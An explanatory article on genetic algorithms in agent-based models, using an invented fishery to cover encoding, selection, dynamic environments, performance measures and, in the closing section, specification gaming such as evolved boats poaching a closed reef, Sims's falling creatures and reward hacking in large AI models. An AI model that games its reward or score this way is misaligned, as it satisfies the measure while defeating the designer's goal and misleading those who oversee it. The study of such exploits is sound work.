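# Genetic Algorithms in Agent-Based Simulation and the Problem of Setting Standards for Their Behaviour

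## What does a genetic algorithm do inside an agent-based simulation?

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many separate decision-makers, called agents, act on and react to a shared environment. The agents may represent households, firms, fish or burglars. The modeller describes the agents and their environment, and the computer calculates what happens when they all act at once. Such models suit systems whose large-scale patterns arise from many small interactions, such as bird flocks or financial markets. In Thomas Schelling's classic 1971 model of segregation, for example, households with only mild preferences about their neighbours sort themselves into separate districts.

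An agent needs a rule for choosing its next action based on its situation. A person usually writes that rule, but sometimes nobody knows what it should be, or it has too many adjustable parts to set by trial and error. Modellers then often use an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that repeatedly copies, varies and selects candidate solutions. The best-known kind is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland and his co-workers developed at the University of Michigan. The algorithm searches for rules that score well on a formula supplied by the modeller. Because nobody wrote the resulting behaviour, it is hard to predict, and it is harder still to hold the agents to a standard of conduct.

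### One generation by hand

An invented fishery illustrates the steps. Twenty boats share a fishing ground with four areas, and each boat has a rule, encoded in five binary digits, for where to fish and how much. The first two digits give the area: 00 is the inshore water, which yields 1 tonne of fish per haul; 01 is the bank, which yields 2 tonnes; 10 is the deep water, which yields 3; and 11 is the reef, which yields 4. Fish are so plentiful on the reef because it is closed to fishing. The last three digits give the number of hauls in a season, from 000 (none) to 111 (seven). A boat with the rule 01011 therefore makes three hauls at the bank and lands 6 tonnes.

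Writing a rule as a string is called encoding. Chattoe and Edmonds, in *Evolutionary Mechanisms*, consider it the step that takes the most human ingenuity. The encoding also determines which rules can evolve. No string of these five digits means "go home when the fish get scarce", so no boat will ever follow that rule, however long the algorithm runs.

Next comes the fitness function, the formula that scores each candidate and so decides which ones the algorithm copies. Here fitness is simply the catch in tonnes. Four of the twenty boats are enough for working by hand:

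| Rule | Meaning | Catch (tonnes) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01011 | bank, 3 hauls | 6 | 20% |
| 10100 | deep water, 4 hauls | 12 | 40% |
| 00010 | inshore, 2 hauls | 2 | 7% |
| 01101 | bank, 5 hauls | 10 | 33% |

Selection uses the scores to decide how many copies of each rule enter the breeding pool. In the common roulette-wheel method, each rule gets a slice of the wheel in proportion to its fitness, so its chance of winning any one spin is its catch divided by the total of 30. Four spins fill the pool's four places. The deep-water rule can expect 4 × 12/30 = 1.6 copies, and the inshore rule about 0.27. Suppose the spins yield two copies of 10100, one each of 01011 and 01101, and none of 00010. Luck plays a part, since the inshore rule had roughly a 24% chance of at least one copy. This randomness is useful because a poor rule may contain a good fragment. Malleson, See and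 colleagues (2014), in *Optimising an Agent-Based Model to Explore the Behaviour of Simulated Burglars*, describe stricter schemes, such as truncation, in which only the best scorers become parents. They warn that too much selection pressure uses up the population's diversity and leaves the search stuck on second-rate solutions.

Crossover then pairs the survivors at random, cuts both strings in each pair at the same random place and swaps the tails. Cutting 10100 and 01101 after the first digit produces the offspring 11101 and 00100. Cutting the other pair, 10100 and 01011, after the third digit produces 10111 and 01000. Finally, mutation flips each digit with a small probability. If it flips the third digit of 01000, a rule for sailing to the bank and making no hauls, the result is 01100, a rule for making four hauls there.

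The new generation (11101, 00100, 10111 and 01100) produces catches of 20, 4, 21 and 8 tonnes, raising the average from 7.5 tonnes to 13.25. The algorithm scores the new strings and repeats the cycle until a stopping condition is met.

The rule that lands 20 tonnes, 11101, fishes on the closed reef. Neither of its parents fished there, but it inherited one digit of its area code from a deep-water rule and the other from a bank rule, and together they form the code for the reef. Nobody programmed this poaching; it arose from ordinary crossover. Fitness counts only tonnes, so in the next round this rule holds 20/53 of the wheel, or 38%. If the designer's objective was a good catch from the open areas, the fitness function rewarded the catch but ignored the closure, and the reef rule is an exploit, meaning behaviour that scores well without achieving the objective.

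### Two standards for the fleet

A behavioural standard is a testable statement of what conduct is required or forbidden, in which situations, with what tolerance and on what evidence. A violation is an act or outcome that the standard forbids. The fishery has two standards. The first forbids boats from fishing in the closed area. It applies to every haul in every season, allows no violations, and is checked against a log of each boat's position. The second allows the fish stock to collapse in at most 1 run in 100, where a run is one complete execution of the simulation from one random starting point.

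A boat can keep to the closed-area standard by its own conduct. The stock standard is different, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose the ground holds 1,000 tonnes of fish and regrows by 200 tonnes in an average season, more in good years and less in bad ones, and count any stock below 100 tonnes as a collapse. If all twenty boats fished like the four in the table, they would take 20 × 7.5 = 150 tonnes a season, and the stock would hold. If they fished like the next generation, they would take 265. Now suppose an inspector deletes the reef rule and the whole fleet adopts 10111, seven hauls in the open deep water. Every boat is obeying the closed-area standard. Together they take 420 tonnes a season, the stock shrinks by 220, and in the fifth average season it is gone. (A fuller simulation would let the catch per haul fall as the fish thinned out, which would slow the decline.)

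No single boat caused this, since one boat's 21 tonnes is about a tenth of what regrows. The standard applies to the population as a whole, and deleting any one rule would not fix the problem. One entry in one boat's log is enough to prove a violation on the reef, but a single collapsed run doesn't show that the fleet has broken its standard, because the standard tolerates a few. Judging whether the fleet complies requires counting how often collapse occurs over many runs.

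### Tuning, evolved behaviour and learning

In the fishery example, the algorithm works directly on the agents' rules, but modellers also use it from outside the simulation to set numbers that the agents do not change. Calvez and Hutzler did this in *Automatic Tuning of Agent-Based Models Using Genetic Algorithms* with a standard model of foraging ants. An ant that finds food lays a chemical on the way back to the nest, and other ants follow the trail. The trails depend on how fast the chemical spreads and how fast it evaporates. The ants do not evolve, and each of the algorithm's 20 candidates is a pair of these rates. To score a pair, the program runs the whole simulation with ten ants and counts the food that reaches the nest between time steps 100 and 200.

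After 100 generations, the best pair of rates was 88.6% for spreading and 8.1% for evaporation, which let the ants exploit all three food sources at once. But trails to an empty source lingered and the ants were slow to move on, a drawback the score did not measure. Calvez and Hutzler warn that a carelessly chosen fitness function yields models that suit that function and perhaps not the designer's goal. The scores were also unreliable because every run involves chance. The food score from a single run differed from the average of 100 runs by about 35%, and the average of ten runs differed from it by about 10%.

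A genetic algorithm can also find a behaviour and then stop, leaving a frozen rule, one that does not change during use. Huse, Strand and Giske, in *Implementing behaviour in individual-based models using neural networks and genetic algorithms*, evolved decision rules for simulated animals that must choose among three feeding patches at each step. One patch has no food and no risk of death. The richest offers a 60% chance of a meal and a 2% risk of death. The right choice depends on how hungry the animal is and how much time remains. A small neural network makes the choice by passing those two inputs through layers of weighted sums, and a string of 63 numbers holds its weights. Huse and colleagues tested 2,000 individuals per generation for 1,000 generations, scored them on survival over 19 time steps, and bred from the best tenth.

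Huse and colleagues picked this problem because it is small enough to solve exactly, so they could compare the evolved networks with the optimal solution. The networks made the optimal choice 96.8% of the time, and their survival rate matched the optimum to two decimal places, at 0.51. The researchers point out that selection acted on survival, and some of the remaining wrong choices barely affected it. A rule can therefore score almost perfectly and still make some wrong choices. To judge whether it meets a standard about particular acts, such as staying off a reef, one would have to examine the remaining 3% of choices.

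In both of these uses, evolution is the modeller's tool and finishes before anyone uses the result. Evolution can also be part of what the simulation depicts. Arifovic (1994), in *Genetic algorithm learning and the cobweb model*, used it to model how firms learn. The firms must decide how much to produce before they know the price. Total output then sets the price through P = A − B × (total output), and a firm producing q has costs of xq + ½ynq², where n is the number of firms. If every firm expects last period's price again and produces accordingly, any departure from the equilibrium price is multiplied by −B/y each period. A high price leads to a glut, then a low price and a shortage. When B/y is above 1, the swings grow without limit. In one set of values that Arifovic used, B/y is 1.05, so each swing is 5% larger than the last.

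Each of Arifovic's firms holds a 30-digit string that encodes a production quantity, rather than making such a forecast. A string's fitness is the profit it earned, and after every market period the strings go through selection, crossover and mutation to set the next period's production. In this basic version, prices did not explode, but they fluctuated for all 200 periods because mutation kept introducing new quantities. Arifovic then added a step called "election", which admits a new string only if it would have earned more than its parents at the last market price. With election, every simulation converged on the theoretical equilibrium. For the values with growing swings, the standard deviation around the equilibrium price of about 1.12 fell from between 0.08 and 0.13 to about 0.01.

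Firms like these make up a still-adapting system, meaning that its decision rules keep evolving while it is in use. The traders in the artificial stock market that Chattoe and Edmonds describe also make up such a system, because they keep evolving their strategies as they trade. Economists still do this kind of work, and Arifovic, Diao and Hanaki (2025) published *An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot*. The difference from a frozen rule is large for anyone setting standards, because a test of Arifovic's firms in period 50 covers strings that may no longer exist in period 60.

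### What the population stands for

Arifovic ran her model in two versions. In one, each firm holds a single string, and the evolving population is the market. In the other, each firm holds several strings, which are its competing ideas about how much to produce, and acts on one at a time. Election brought both versions to the same equilibrium, but Chattoe (1998), in *Just How (Un)realistic are Evolutionary Algorithms as Representations of Social Processes?*, argues that the choice between them is not a matter of taste. A modeller has to say what the population represents and then justify each step of the algorithm under that interpretation.

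Chattoe starts from the genetic algorithm's origin as an engineering tool for finding the best value of a fixed function. A fitness function that compares all candidates from outside suits that job well. Chattoe likens it to husbandry, where the breeder decides what makes a good cow. A model of social life has no equivalent of the breeder, so each step of the algorithm becomes a claim about what people do, and some of these claims are odd.

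If each string is a firm, copying in proportion to profit may mean that failing firms go bankrupt and new ones replace them. But the new firms must then somehow imitate only the successful ones, and it is unclear why the struggling firms could not have done the same. Or it may mean that existing firms copy each other, in which case they must be able to see profits across the whole market. Crossover is even harder to explain, since one firm would have to see another's thinking and copy part of its plan intact. Chattoe and Edmonds later added that the firms would all need to share the same arbitrary code, in which inserting a fragment one place too far to the left doubles the number it represents. The reading in which the strings are ideas in one mind is more plausible, since a firm may well know its own ideas, though it usually cannot tell how good one is without trying it.

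This is a little unfair to Arifovic, who did offer an interpretation. Copying represents firms imitating successful rivals, reinforced by investors who will not fund unprofitable production, and election requires only last period's price, which every firm has seen. She also compared her simulated firms with human sellers in twelve laboratory markets run by the economist Wellford. Prices in those markets fluctuated around the equilibrium and did not explode, even where they should have under the simple forecasting rule. But the human sellers never stayed at the equilibrium for a whole experiment either. In that respect, the basic version of the algorithm, which keeps fluctuating, looks more realistic than the version with election, which Chattoe says Arifovic introduced to cure a "problem" of non-convergence. The cure is also fragile. Chattoe and Edmonds cite a 1994 result by Olivetti in which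 convergence failed once demand included random noise.

In the fishery, the number of violations depends on what the strings represent. If each string is a boat, 11101 is a boat poaching on the reef. If the strings are ideas in one skipper's head, 11101 is a violation only once the skipper acts on it. Here each of the twenty boats carries one rule, so every poaching string counts as a violation.

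### When misconduct is the finding

Whether an evolved rule that sends boats to the reef is a fault depends on what the simulation is for. Suppose a fisheries ministry wants to know whether skippers would respect a proposed reserve, and builds a simulated fishery in which the boats represent real skippers. Boats on the reef are then the result the ministry needs, and a programmer who blocked area code 11 would have hidden it. If a company instead installs the evolved rules in software that tells working boats where to go, the same five digits are a fault, because they would send real boats to the reef.

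The simulated burglars of Malleson and colleagues fall clearly on the ministry's side of this line. They live on a map of part of Leeds, where each commits an average of one burglary a day and nobody catches or punishes them. They have no other purpose, so a standard that forbade burglary would leave nothing to study. The model's description of burglary can be wrong, however, so the fitness function measures how far the simulated burglaries differ from those the police recorded in 2001, and the algorithm tunes the seven weights in the burglars' decisions to reduce that error. The best weights were high for how visible a house is to neighbours and passers-by (0.98 to 1.00) and low for how easy it is to enter (0.24 to 0.29).

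These results are preliminary, as Malleson and colleagues say. With 20 candidates, each round took about 20 hours of computing, and the algorithm ran for only three rounds. One set of weights had errors of 1.372, 1.362 and 1.372 on successive evaluations, so the final set's error of 1.365 is not an improvement distinguishable from chance. This lack of evidence about people is a serious weakness in a model of burglars, and better behaviour by the agents would not fix it.

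Chattoe and Edmonds distinguish instrumental models, which serve whatever goal the programmer has, from descriptive ones, which are judged only against the evidence about what they describe. The same rules can move from descriptive to instrumental use unchanged. If the company buys the ministry's model, the closed-area standard, which did not belong in the study, applies from the day the rules are used on board. By then, selection has had many generations in which to spread poaching through the simulated fleet.

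## How do evolving agents keep up when conditions change, and how is that measured?

So far the fishery's fitness function has been the same in every season, with each haul yielding 2 tonnes at the bank and 3 in the deep water. When conditions change, a rule's score also depends on the time, so modellers write the fitness function as f(x,t), where x is the candidate (here a boat's five digits) and t is the time. Suppose the fish move in season 50, and from then on each haul yields 3 tonnes at the bank and 2 in the deep water. The score of rule 10111, seven hauls in the deep water, falls from f(10111, 49) = 21 tonnes to f(10111, 50) = 14. The best rule that stays off the closed reef is now 01111, seven hauls at the bank.

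The difficulty of following a changing problem depends on how often and how severely it changes. Researchers usually express frequency as the number of candidate solutions the algorithm can evaluate between changes, and severity as the size of each change. Hasani-Shoreh, Ameca-Alducin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Behaviour of Differential Evolution for Problems with Dynamic Linear Constraints*, built test problems in which a limit on the permitted solutions shifts after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 evaluations, by a random amount of up to 5, 15 or 25 units.

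A claim that a method "keeps up" means little unless it states how large and how frequent the changes are. *On the performance of a hybrid genetic algorithm in dynamic environments* (2013) reports that its hybrid algorithm had an average error of 1.63 when the optimum moved in small straight steps and 22.48 when the steps were fifty times larger. With 10,000 evaluations between changes, the hybrid's error was 0.33 and a rival method's was 25.72. With only 1,000 evaluations, the hybrid did worse than the rival, with an error of 85.15 against 44.24.

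The source of the change also matters. *Detect and Act* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes environments that change for outside reasons from systems whose state depends on earlier decisions. Fish moving to follow warmer water is an example of outside change, while a stock shrinking because the fleet overfished it depends on earlier decisions. Change caused by other evolving agents also belongs to the second kind. Most of the methods and measures below come from work on outside change.

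### Why a converged population adapts badly

By season 49, selection has spread the best legal rule, 10111, to all twenty boats. Crossing two identical strings produces the same string, so only mutation can produce anything new. A boat can move from the deep water (10) to the bank (01) only if both area digits flip. If each digit flips with a probability of 1%, both flip in one copy in 10,000, or about once in 500 generations for twenty boats. Flipping them one at a time is little easier. Flipping only the first digit sends the boat inshore, where seven hauls bring in 7 tonnes, half of what the other boats land, and flipping only the second sends it to the reef.

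In *On the Use of Diversity Mechanisms in Dynamic Constrained Continuous Optimization*, Hasani-Shoreh and Neumann (2019) measured this loss of variety in differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm that makes a new candidate by adding the difference between two existing candidates to a third. When the candidates are nearly identical, the differences are close to zero, so the new candidates are almost the same as the old ones. Without any countermeasure, the population's spread (its standard deviation divided by its mean) fell from 1 to almost 0 in the 45 generations before the first change. It did not recover afterwards, and the search for each new optimum was very slow.

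In Arifovic's market, the election step calmed prices by rejecting some new strings, but those strings are the variety that firms would need if the market changed.

### Restoring variety

Some remedies start by detecting the change. The algorithm rescores a few candidates, and if any score differs from the recorded one, it infers that conditions have changed. Hasani-Shoreh and Neumann rescored the first and the middle member of the population, then the whole population if either score had changed. The check misses any change that doesn't affect the rescored candidates. For example, rescoring a boat that fishes in deep water won't reveal a change inshore. The check also gives false alarms in a simulation that involves chance, such as Calvez and Hutzler's ant model, because a second score would nearly always differ from the first, even under the same conditions.

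Once alerted to a change, the algorithm can temporarily raise the mutation rate, a method called hypermutation. At 10% per digit, both area digits flip in one copy in 100, so a boat should appear at the bank after about five generations instead of 500. But only 59% of copies are unaltered, compared with 95% at the lower rate.

Another method, random immigrants, replaces a few members with random strings in every generation and needs no detector. Three of the 32 possible strings would legally beat the fleet's 14 tonnes, by making five, six or seven hauls at the bank. With two newcomers a season, one of these should turn up within five or six seasons. But random newcomers will also include forbidden rules as long as the encoding contains them. Seven of the 32 strings fish on the reef, so a new poacher should arrive every two or three seasons.

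Variety can also come from changing who competes with whom. In crowding, a new candidate competes for a place with the most similar existing member, so a good deep-water rule cannot push out the only inshore one. In fitness sharing, the algorithm divides each candidate's score by the number of candidates close to it, including itself. Nineteen identical boats landing 14 tonnes each would then score 14/19 = 0.74, while a lone inshore boat would keep its full score of 7. The search can then use the inshore water as a stepping stone to the bank. *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (Hughes, 2016) describes fitness sharing and several related methods.

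Hasani-Shoreh and Neumann compared five such methods on 22 test problems, and crowding did best on most of them. Random newcomers had mixed results. On one changing problem without constraints, they cut the average error from 0.62 to 0.03. On another, where few solutions were permitted, they raised it from 0.88 to 1.45 because most newcomers broke the constraints and could not compete. On a problem that never changed, they raised it from 0.03 to 0.44. Variety can increase error when conditions are stable, so a designer who doesn't know how often conditions will change cannot say whether adding it will help overall.

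Other methods rely on some regularity in the changes. A memory stores good candidates and puts them back later. If the fish return to the deep water every winter, a stored 10111 can be reused at once. The memory doesn't help if conditions never recur, and it can do harm if the rules have changed in the meantime, because a reef rule stored before the reef was closed would come back too. Prediction places candidates where the optimum seems to be heading, often using a neural network trained on its past positions. This takes computing time away from the search, so *Neural Networks in Evolutionary Dynamic Constrained Optimization* (2020) reports the share of running time spent on the network.

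Finally, the designer can divide the population. In the island models Hughes describes, several groups evolve separately and occasionally exchange a few members. One group might stay at the bank while another works the deep water, so that some agents are already in whichever area improves. But each group is smaller and searches its area less thoroughly.

### Where a single candidate gets lost

A population can sometimes follow a moving optimum without any of these devices. Dang, Jansen and Lehre (2016) proved this for a broad class of problems in *Populations can be essential in tracking dynamic optima*, and showed that an algorithm that keeps only one candidate solution fails on at least one of them.

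The example uses strings of n digits and a hidden target string. A string scores 1 if it differs from the target in at most r places, and 0 otherwise. From time to time, a few of the target's digits change. The single-candidate algorithm makes a mutated copy of its one string and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original.

Suppose the string starts exactly on target. Because nearly all its digits are right, most mutations add an error, but the score stays at 1 until there are more than r errors, so the string drifts to the edge of the winning region. From there, each move of the target has a fair chance of leaving the string outside, where every string scores 0 and selection can't guide it back. Most of its digits are still right, so further mutations mostly add errors and take it farther from the target. Dang and colleagues proved that when r is below about 15% of n, the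 algorithm spends only an exponentially small proportion of its time in the winning region.

The population algorithm replaces all its members in every generation. It makes each new string by selecting a parent and mutating it, without crossover. The proof requires change to be slow enough that a currently optimal string has at least some fixed probability ρ of mutating into one that is optimal at any point during the next generation. Selection must also be strong enough to make up for offspring that are not optimal. For small fractions γ, the chance of picking a parent from the best γ of the population must exceed γ/ρ by a fixed margin.

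Some illustrative numbers show why this works. Let ρ be one half, and let the best 45% of strings become parents. If 20% of the population is optimal, a randomly chosen parent is optimal with probability 0.20/0.45, or 44%, and its offspring with probability at least 22%. On average, therefore, the optimal share does not fall below 20% from one generation to the next. It can still do so by chance, but this is less likely in larger populations. The probability in a given generation is about 32% for a population of 20, 0.8% for 2,000, and less than one in ten million for 10,000. Because the risk shrinks exponentially with population size, it stays small in a large population even when added up over a very large number of generations.

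The population must not be too large either, because the target may move several times before the algorithm finishes scoring a huge generation. The other assumptions are harder to meet in an agent-based simulation. Dang and colleagues start the population inside the winning region and leave open how it would rebuild after losing its optimal members. They also assume that scores contain no noise and that the search has no influence on how the problem changes, and neither assumption holds in a fishery. "Tracking" here means only that some constant share of the candidates is optimal. In the example above, four fifths of the population may not be optimal, so tracking in this sense is little use for a standard that applies to every boat.

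### Evolving rules that already cope

Agents can evolve a rule that works across the whole range of conditions, instead of adapting quickly after each change. Such a rule can be frozen, so the agents in use are the same ones that were tested. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, asked what conditions during evolution produce such robust agents.

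The agents were neural networks that balance two poles on a moving cart. The starting position and the slope and friction of the ground varied from trial to trial, and the network could sense the slope and friction. A trial lasted up to 1,000 time steps, and fitness was the fraction of them for which the cart stayed on its track with both poles up, averaged over a set of trials. Each of 100 parents produced one mutated offspring per generation, and the best 100 of the 200 survived. In one version of the experiment the set of trials never changed, in another it was replaced every generation, and in a third it was replaced every 100 generations. Each version was limited to 50 million trials.

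Milano and colleagues then tested the best evolved networks on 1,000 random trials. At the best settings for each version, the average score out of 1,000 was 658.7 with a fixed set, 709.5 with a new set every generation, and 760.2 with a new set every 100 generations. Because they compared settings on the same kind of test, these figures may be slightly too high, but the three versions ranked in the same order under identical settings (562.9, 665.6 and 745.2). Intervals from 10 to 200 generations worked about equally well.

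Milano and colleagues tested whether changing conditions speed up evolution by sooner or later producing a lucky set of trials. They evolved copies of the same populations in 100 different environments and found that none gave a special boost. They then compared networks with their ancestors from 100 generations earlier, counting the trials that one could solve and the other could not. Behaviour had changed most under moderate variation, and networks from lineages that changed more also scored better (a correlation of 0.52). They suggest that new conditions introduce new variations that evolution can use, and that those conditions must then last long enough for selection to build on them, though the correlation does not prove this.

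A robust rule is possible only if a single rule can work in all the conditions the agents meet. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a study of evolving robots, separates conflicting from non-conflicting change. A change of terrain is non-conflicting, because a robot can learn a gait that works on any rugged ground. A reversal of the rewarded direction of travel is conflicting, because every step that used to earn points now loses them. A sensor that indicates the right direction removes the difficulty, since one rule can then cover both cases. The fishery's shift at season 50 is a conflicting change, because no five-digit string is best both before and after it. The boats have no sensors, so either they need a richer encoding that responds to where the fish are, or the fleet has to keep evolving.

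### Learning when to respond

In all the methods above, a person decides what counts as a change and how to respond. Gao and colleagues used a neural network for both. Their system, Meta-DO, controls a particle swarm, a relative of the genetic algorithm in which each moving candidate is pulled towards the best position it has found and the best the swarm has found. Three numbers set its momentum and the strength of the two pulls. At every step, the network sets those numbers based on ten features of each candidate's situation. One feature signals change by comparing new and old scores for a small archive of good positions, but no person sets the threshold or the response.

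Gao and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) on 64 artificial problems. The reward counted only improvement beyond what the change in conditions had itself caused. Meta-DO was compared with eight hand-designed algorithms on 32 more problems from the same generator, and it had the lowest error on 29. One of the eight, a 2025 algorithm by Signorelli and Yaman, works without explicitly detecting changes. The three problems on which Meta-DO did not have the lowest error were all among the ten that switched abruptly from one mathematical function to another.

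Without retraining, the network also steered a simulated unmanned boat among moving obstacles. Depending on the scenario, the boat reached the target without a collision in 30% to 90% of episodes, while the same swarm without the network managed 10% at best. That is a large improvement, but still a poor safety record. No one has explicitly programmed how such a system responds to change, so its response too can only be known by testing.

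According to *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025), most optimisers built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, still fix their prompts and procedures before the search begins and change little as results come in. The survey identifies the central difficulty as adapting continually without drifting uncontrollably, losing solutions that satisfy the constraints, or repeatedly rediscovering old strategies.

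### The choice of measure picks the winner

To compare any of these methods, researchers need a number for how well an algorithm keeps up. Error at a given moment is the gap between the best possible score, f(x*,t), and the best score the algorithm has found under the current conditions, f(x_best,t). The usual summary is offline error, the average gap over a whole run of N evaluations:

offline error = (1/N) × Σ |f(x*,t) − f(x_best,t)|

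*AbCD* (2023), which presents a software framework for building such algorithms, describes this as the field's most frequently used measure. Some researchers average over generations instead of single evaluations. Others look only at the last moment before each change, when the algorithm has had all the time it is going to get. With T periods between changes, this is

error before change = (1/T) × Σ |f(x*,t) − f(x_last,t)|

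where x_last is the best candidate at the end of period t.

Which of two fleets does better can depend on the measure used. In this example, the error is the best boat's shortfall in tonnes. After every change, Fleet A's errors over five generations are 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0, while Fleet B's error is always 3. Fleet B has the lower offline error, because it averages 3 and Fleet A averages 20/5 = 4. But Fleet A has the lower error before the change, ending at 0 compared with Fleet B's 3.

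Which fleet a designer should prefer depends on how the catch is used. A village that eats the catch every season is better off with Fleet B. If changes are rare, the bad seasons matter less. With ten generations between changes, Fleet A averages 20/10 = 2 and does better on both measures.

Two further measures describe the path between changes. The absolute recovery rate, which appears in *Using Neural Networks and Diversifying Differential Evolution for Dynamic Optimisation* (2020), adds up how far the best score has improved since the start of the period, generation by generation. It then divides this by what the sum would be if the algorithm had been at the optimum throughout:

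recovery in one period = Σ |f_best(G) − f_best(1)| / (number of generations × |f* − f_best(1)|)

Here f_best(G) is the best score by generation G and f* is the optimum. The final figure is the average over all periods. Fleet A has improved by 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10 tonnes. These add up to 30 out of a possible 50 (5 × 10), which gives 0.6. Fleet B never improves and gets 0.

Stability, one of Hughes's measures, is about how much the change itself hurts performance. Accuracy is the best score rescaled to run from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the optimum), and the loss of stability is any fall in accuracy from one moment to the next, max(0, accuracy before − accuracy after). If the worst possible error is 20 tonnes, Fleet A's accuracy drops from 1 to 0.5 at every change, while Fleet B's does not drop.

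| Measure | Fleet A (10, 6, 3, 1, 0) | Fleet B (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline error | 4 | 3 | B |
| Error before change | 0 | 3 | A |
| Recovery rate | 0.6 | 0 | A |
| Fall in accuracy at a change | 0.5 | 0 | B |

Published comparisons also contain such reversals. On two of Hasani-Shoreh and Neumann's test problems, random newcomers had the lowest average error over the run, but crowding was closer to the optimum at the end of each period.

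How runs are combined can have the same effect. *MMAO-Dyn* (Xu and Ma, 2026) tests a hand-designed algorithm whose agents earn and spend "energy", with an extra reserve for exploration after each change. Over 216 runs, the algorithm's mean offline error was 28.07, against 34.65 for a simple particle swarm. Yet Xu and Ma also report that when the runs were paired by problem and random seed, their algorithm lost 151 of the 216 comparisons. The swarm did better on smooth problems, where errors are small, but much worse on a rugged family, where errors are large enough to dominate the mean.

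### When the best candidate breaks a rule

All of these measures use the best candidate, which may be a boat that is poaching. After the shift, the best legal catch is 21 tonnes, but a boat that poaches by making seven hauls on the reef lands 28. Its error is |21 − 28| = 7, while a legal boat that lands 12 has an error of 9, so the poaching boat appears closer to the optimum.

Modified offline error is meant to prevent this. In the version that Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues use, whenever the best candidate breaks a constraint, its score is replaced by that of the worst candidate in the population. If the worst boat in the fleet lands 7 tonnes inshore, the error for that generation becomes 14. But the correction has no effect if the whole fleet is on the reef making seven hauls each, because the worst boat also lands 28 tonnes and the error is 7 again. When no candidate is permissible, *Neural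 Networks in Evolutionary Dynamic Constrained Optimization* instead uses the worst value that any permissible candidate could have. In the fishery, that is the value for a boat that makes no hauls, which gives an error of 21. Both versions have the same name, so a reader has to check which one a published figure uses.

Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues themselves regard the measure as biased, since it penalizes an algorithm for passing through forbidden solutions early in a period even if it ends on a permitted one. They propose instead to rank algorithms by the total constraint violation of each one's best solution just before a change, using the score only to break ties. On one of their test problems, an algorithm with a modified offline error of 115.8 ranked above one with 60.0.

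The ranking suits a designer who cares most about the constraints, but it only compares algorithms with each other. When Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues imposed several constraints at once, most of their experiments produced no permitted solution, and the algorithm that broke the constraints least ranked first.

### When nobody knows the optimum

The error formulas all require the best possible score, which is easy to supply for an artificial test problem but unknown in most simulations. One substitute is the score of the best solution found by a much longer search under each set of conditions, which Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues used as their reference. This takes a lot of computation when each evaluation means running a whole simulation. If the long search also misses the optimum, the errors calculated from it will be too small.

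Comparing two methods often doesn't require knowing the optimum. If both face exactly the same changes and neither can beat the optimum, it cancels out, and the gap between their offline errors equals the gap between their average best scores. Hughes measures this average directly and calls it offline performance. It shows which method did better and by how much, but not how far either fell short of the optimum.

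A useful way to test an algorithm's response to change is to run the algorithm without it. When Xu and Ma did this, the mean error rose from 28.07 to 29.20, so the response helped a little. Switching off only the part that refreshes old memories gave an error of 28.03, no worse than the full method. They also averaged the error over the first five and the first ten steps after each change, and the same windows can be used with raw scores. Gao and colleagues divide each error by the error of 100 random candidates, which puts problems of different sizes on one scale. Where the optimum is unknown, a designer can report raw scores alongside those of random rules.

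When scores are noisy, the best of twenty is usually a lucky one, so a record of the best score per generation overstates how good the agents are. Scoring the chosen rule again in fresh runs, as Milano and colleagues did with their 1,000 test trials, removes most of that bias.

None of this covers the case where the agents' own actions change the conditions. Two fleets that start with the same stock soon have different stocks because their catches differ, so the optimum no longer cancels out when their errors are compared. The error can also be misleading, because a fleet that has emptied the fishing ground has an offline error of zero from that season on, when no rule could produce a catch. To tell that fleet from a successful one, a modeller has to record the catch and the remaining stock over the whole run.

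## Why do evolved agents meet the stated objective in unwanted ways?

After the fish move to the bank in season 50, the converged fleet needs about 500 generations to find the best legal rule, 01111, because two digits have to flip at once. The reef rule, 11111, lands 28 tonnes and needs only one flip, which happens about once in 100 copies, so a fleet of twenty will probably produce a poacher within ten generations.

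The poacher then spreads because it catches twice as much as each of the other boats. Under roulette-wheel selection, this roughly doubles the ratio of poachers to other boats in each generation. If one boat in twenty starts as a poacher, poachers make up 63% of the fleet after five generations and 98% after ten. The first poacher has about a 14% chance of leaving no copies, but if that happens, another will soon appear.

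Selection acts on the score alone, and the score leaves out most of what a boat does. Three hauls on the reef and four at the bank both land 12 tonnes, so to the algorithm they are equally good. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this loss of information compression. Their survey covers large AI models, where researchers usually call exploits "reward hacking". They write the gap between what the designer wants, r\*, and what the score measures, r̃, as

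Δ = r\* − r̃

If the designer counts poached fish as worthless, the bank rule has a gap of 21 − 21 = 0 and the reef rule a gap of 0 − 28 = −28. An exploit becomes likely when the search can raise r̃ more easily by widening the gap than by improving r\*. Early in a search, r̃ and r\* tend to rise together. In the fishery, boats at first improve mainly by making more hauls. Stronger selection then leads the search to behaviour that the score's designer never considered. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about why exploits get worse as models become more capable.

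### Four cases

The reef is closer than the bank only because of how the fishery encodes its rules, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) observes that loopholes are often easier to reach than the intended skill. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on several mailing lists for first-hand accounts of surprising results and chose 32 from 90 submissions. They sorted the accounts into four groups. Two concern exploits, either of fitness functions that did not capture what the researcher wanted or of bugs that evolution exposed. The other two cover solutions that went beyond what the researcher expected and solutions that resembled those in nature.

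In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to move the joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and scored each one on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over instead, and some turned a somersault to carry the motion further. Falling needs no coordination between limbs, so evolution could reach it by changing the body alone. Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to settle before the scoring began.

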